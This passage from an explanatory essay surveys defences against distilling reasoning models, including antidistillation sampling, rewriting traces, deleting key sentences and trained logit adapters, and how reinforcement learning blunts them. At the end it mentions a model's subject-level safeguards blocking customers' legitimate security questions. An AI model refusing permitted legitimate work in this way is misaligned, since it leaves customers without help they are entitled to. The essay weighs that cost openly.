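where η is the size of the step, *p*(*x*; θ) is the probability the proxy gives to the token, and ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. Calculating this separately for every possible token would take far too long. But the same product of ∇ℓ and ∇log *p* also shows how the token's probability changes if the proxy gets slightly worse at the task:

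Δ(*x*) = [log *p*(*x*; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log *p*(*x*; θ)] / ε,

for a small number ε. The owner can therefore keep two copies of the proxy, one intact and one slightly damaged, and compare their predictions. Tokens that the damaged copy considers more likely are bad for students. The teacher then picks tokens with probabilities proportional to

exp(log *p*_T(*x*) / τ + λΔ(*x*)),

where *p*_T is the teacher's normal probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets how strongly the method interferes.

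For example, suppose the teacher is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, at a temperature of 1. If λΔ is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the probabilities become 36% and 64%, so the teacher now usually picks the second token instead of the first.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on school and competition maths, using a student from a different model family than the proxy. They compared it with raising the teacher's temperature, which also spoils the traces. Raising the temperature enough to make the student worse than it was before distillation cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could still answer 70% of the questions correctly when the student was made that much worse.

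The published traces show how this changes the text. At a teacher accuracy of 82%, an answer about a girl saving for a wallet reads normally until it calls her "Stingy Betty". At 71%, an answer about a painter's income begins with a string of unrelated words and a statement that the model isn't designed for such calculations, followed by a solution to the problem. At 28%, long stretches of the answer are fragments in several languages. All three answers end with the correct number.

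The final answer can stay correct while the reasoning becomes useless, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of what customers still get. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call this "anti-distillation hacking" in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) add that obvious faults weaken the protection, because a competitor can recognise the spoiled traces and leave them out.

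### Changing the reasoning but keeping the answer

Another approach is to let the teacher finish its answer normally and then edit only the reasoning. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) use a small model to remove remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and to move each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it.

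The first change targets tokens that the student finds surprising, because these affect its training most. If *p*_i is the probability that the student gives to token *i* and *p*_y is the probability of the token that the teacher actually wrote, the squared size of the training signal at the student's output is

Σ *p*_i² + 1 − 2*p*_y.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 90%, the result is 0.02. If the student gave it 10%, the result is 1.62, which is 81 times as large. Ding and colleagues found that words like "Hmm" and "Wait" remained surprising throughout training, although they seem to add little to the reasoning.

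The second change puts the conclusion of a proof first. People can easily follow a proof in this order, and mathematicians often write that way. But a language model writes one token at a time, so it has to state the result before working it out.

Most of the 31 people who compared pairs of traces judged the edited ones about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries. The editing model added about 4% to a large teacher's computation. But the edits gave only modest protection. On a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems, a fairly large student solved 46.9% after learning from edited traces and 54.2% after learning from the originals, a difference of about two problems.

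The removed words may also matter more than they seem. Kim, Luo and colleagues found that a model reasoned much worse after training on answers that rarely expressed doubt.

Hartman and colleagues use this more directly. Their method deletes whole sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, which interpretability researchers call thought anchors. It finds them by looking for sentences that certain parts of the teacher's network keep drawing on much later in the text. It deletes plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks first, since these guide the reasoning without adding facts or calculations. As evidence that students pick up these anchors, Hartman and colleagues compared the five sentences that mattered most for the teacher with the five that mattered most for a student. On maths problems, the overlap rose from 0.33 before distillation to 0.41 afterwards. The increase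 is small, and the overlap was already considerable before distillation.

They also state the problem as a game in which the owner must not make the changes too obvious:

max over traces *D* in *B* of [min over training methods *A* of Loss(*A*(*D*))].

*B* is the set of altered traces that are sufficiently hard to detect, and *A*(*D*) is the student produced by training on *D* with method *A*. The owner wants the student's loss to be high even if the competitor responds with the best available training method. Earlier defences considered only one or a few training methods. Hartman and colleagues' method limits how many sentences it deletes, which also limits how easily a competitor can tell the edited traces from normal ones.

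Dao and colleagues train the protection into the teacher in advance. They leave the teacher's own weights unchanged and add a small adapter, an extra component that corrects its score for each possible next token:

new scores = original scores + δ · correction.

The owner can set δ from 0 (the original teacher) to 1 (full protection). During training, a proxy student shows where imitation is most fragile, and the adapter shifts probabilities there. Other training objectives keep the text close to what the teacher would normally write.

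The objectives for protection and quality can pull in opposite directions. If **g**_q and **g**_p are the directions in which they would change the adapter, the weight on protection is

max(0, κ − **g**_q · **g**_p / ‖**g**_p‖²),

where κ sets the minimum amount of protection. With κ = 1, the weight is 0 if the quality objective already moves the adapter fully in the protective direction. It rises to 1.5 if the quality objective undoes half of that movement. Once trained, the adapter no longer needs the proxy, so it slows the teacher down much less than antidistillation sampling does.

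| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Harm to the student | Readability | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling (Savani and colleagues) | About 70% when the student ends up worse than before | Can cancel all gains from distillation | Nonsense words at stronger settings | Faults are easy to spot |
| Rewriting (Ding and colleagues) | Unchanged | About 7 percentage points for a large student | About as informative as the original | Missing self-talk and unusual order may give it away |
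| Deleting key sentences (Hartman and colleagues) | Unchanged | Consistently worse students in several tests | Coherent, with fewer plans and checks | Limited by the number of deletions |
| Trained adapter (Dao and colleagues) | Close to the original | Substantially less successful imitation | Cleaner than antidistillation sampling | Avoids unlikely tokens that would stand out |

These results come from different teachers, students and tests, so they don't establish which defence is best. Still, the methods that preserve the teacher's answer and text can count as successful without seriously harming the student, while the method with the clearest evidence of such harm also damages the teacher's text most visibly.

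### Students that also learn from rewards

Researchers usually test these defences by measuring the student immediately after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, because developers of reasoning models often follow distillation with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. In most of their comparisons, reinforcement learning alone worked better than distillation alone, and the combination worked best.

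They then tested antidistillation sampling on students trained by distillation and then by reinforcement learning. At low and moderate strengths, the defence made students worse after distillation, but the difference nearly disappeared after reinforcement learning. These students also ended up better than if they had never learned from the teacher. Only a very strong setting did lasting harm, and it reduced the teacher's own accuracy by 86% of its normal level. Even the weakest setting reduced it by 10%, which Javaheri and colleagues consider too much for a commercial product.

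A likely reason is that distillation and rewards contribute different things. The traces make the student more likely to find a correct solution at least once in many attempts. Rewards then reinforce the attempts that worked. Faults in the traces matter less once the student has its own evidence of what is correct.

The experiments used small models and maths problems, and the test of antidistillation sampling doesn't directly show how well edited traces or adapters would work as defences. Javaheri and colleagues still expect similar problems for any defence that obscures the text without making it less useful to customers. A researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a competitor who wants to train on it.

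### What concealment costs and which learners it fails against

An expert can hide a reward without giving up much of it when several ways of acting are almost equally good, which is often the case. The woman gives up 1.4% of her utility to reduce the margin by more than 40%. The thief gives up more, a quarter of his first night's reward, because his opponent expects deception. A language model's owner has a further difficulty because customers and competitors get the same text. Editing only the reasoning protects the accuracy of the final answer, but customers who want to understand the reasoning still lose whatever the edits remove.

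Neither kind of concealment works against every learner. Hiding a reward does little to prevent copying. A competitor who copied the woman's three coffees and one and a half cakes would also get within 1.4% of the best possible utility, without knowing why she chose them. Spoiling a maths model's reasoning still leaves its goal obvious, which is to find the correct answer. A student that can check its own answers can use that goal to correct what it copied.

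A learner that expects concealment is also harder to fool. The guard does better once she stops taking the thief's first visit at face value, and a competitor can discard traces that look spoiled. Concealment lasts longest when the learner cannot independently check what it has learned and has few chances to watch the expert pursue the real goal.

Owners can also limit access to demonstrations instead of altering them. Javaheri and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across many requests, since a single request from a competitor may look just like one from a customer. This is difficult to do in real time if the requests come from many accounts. Refusing certain subjects is simpler. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against answering cybersecurity questions, which reportedly stopped a competitor from using its answers to improve a model's skills in that field. The safeguards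 also block customers' legitimate security questions, so refusing a subject makes sense only when the danger outweighs the loss to customers.
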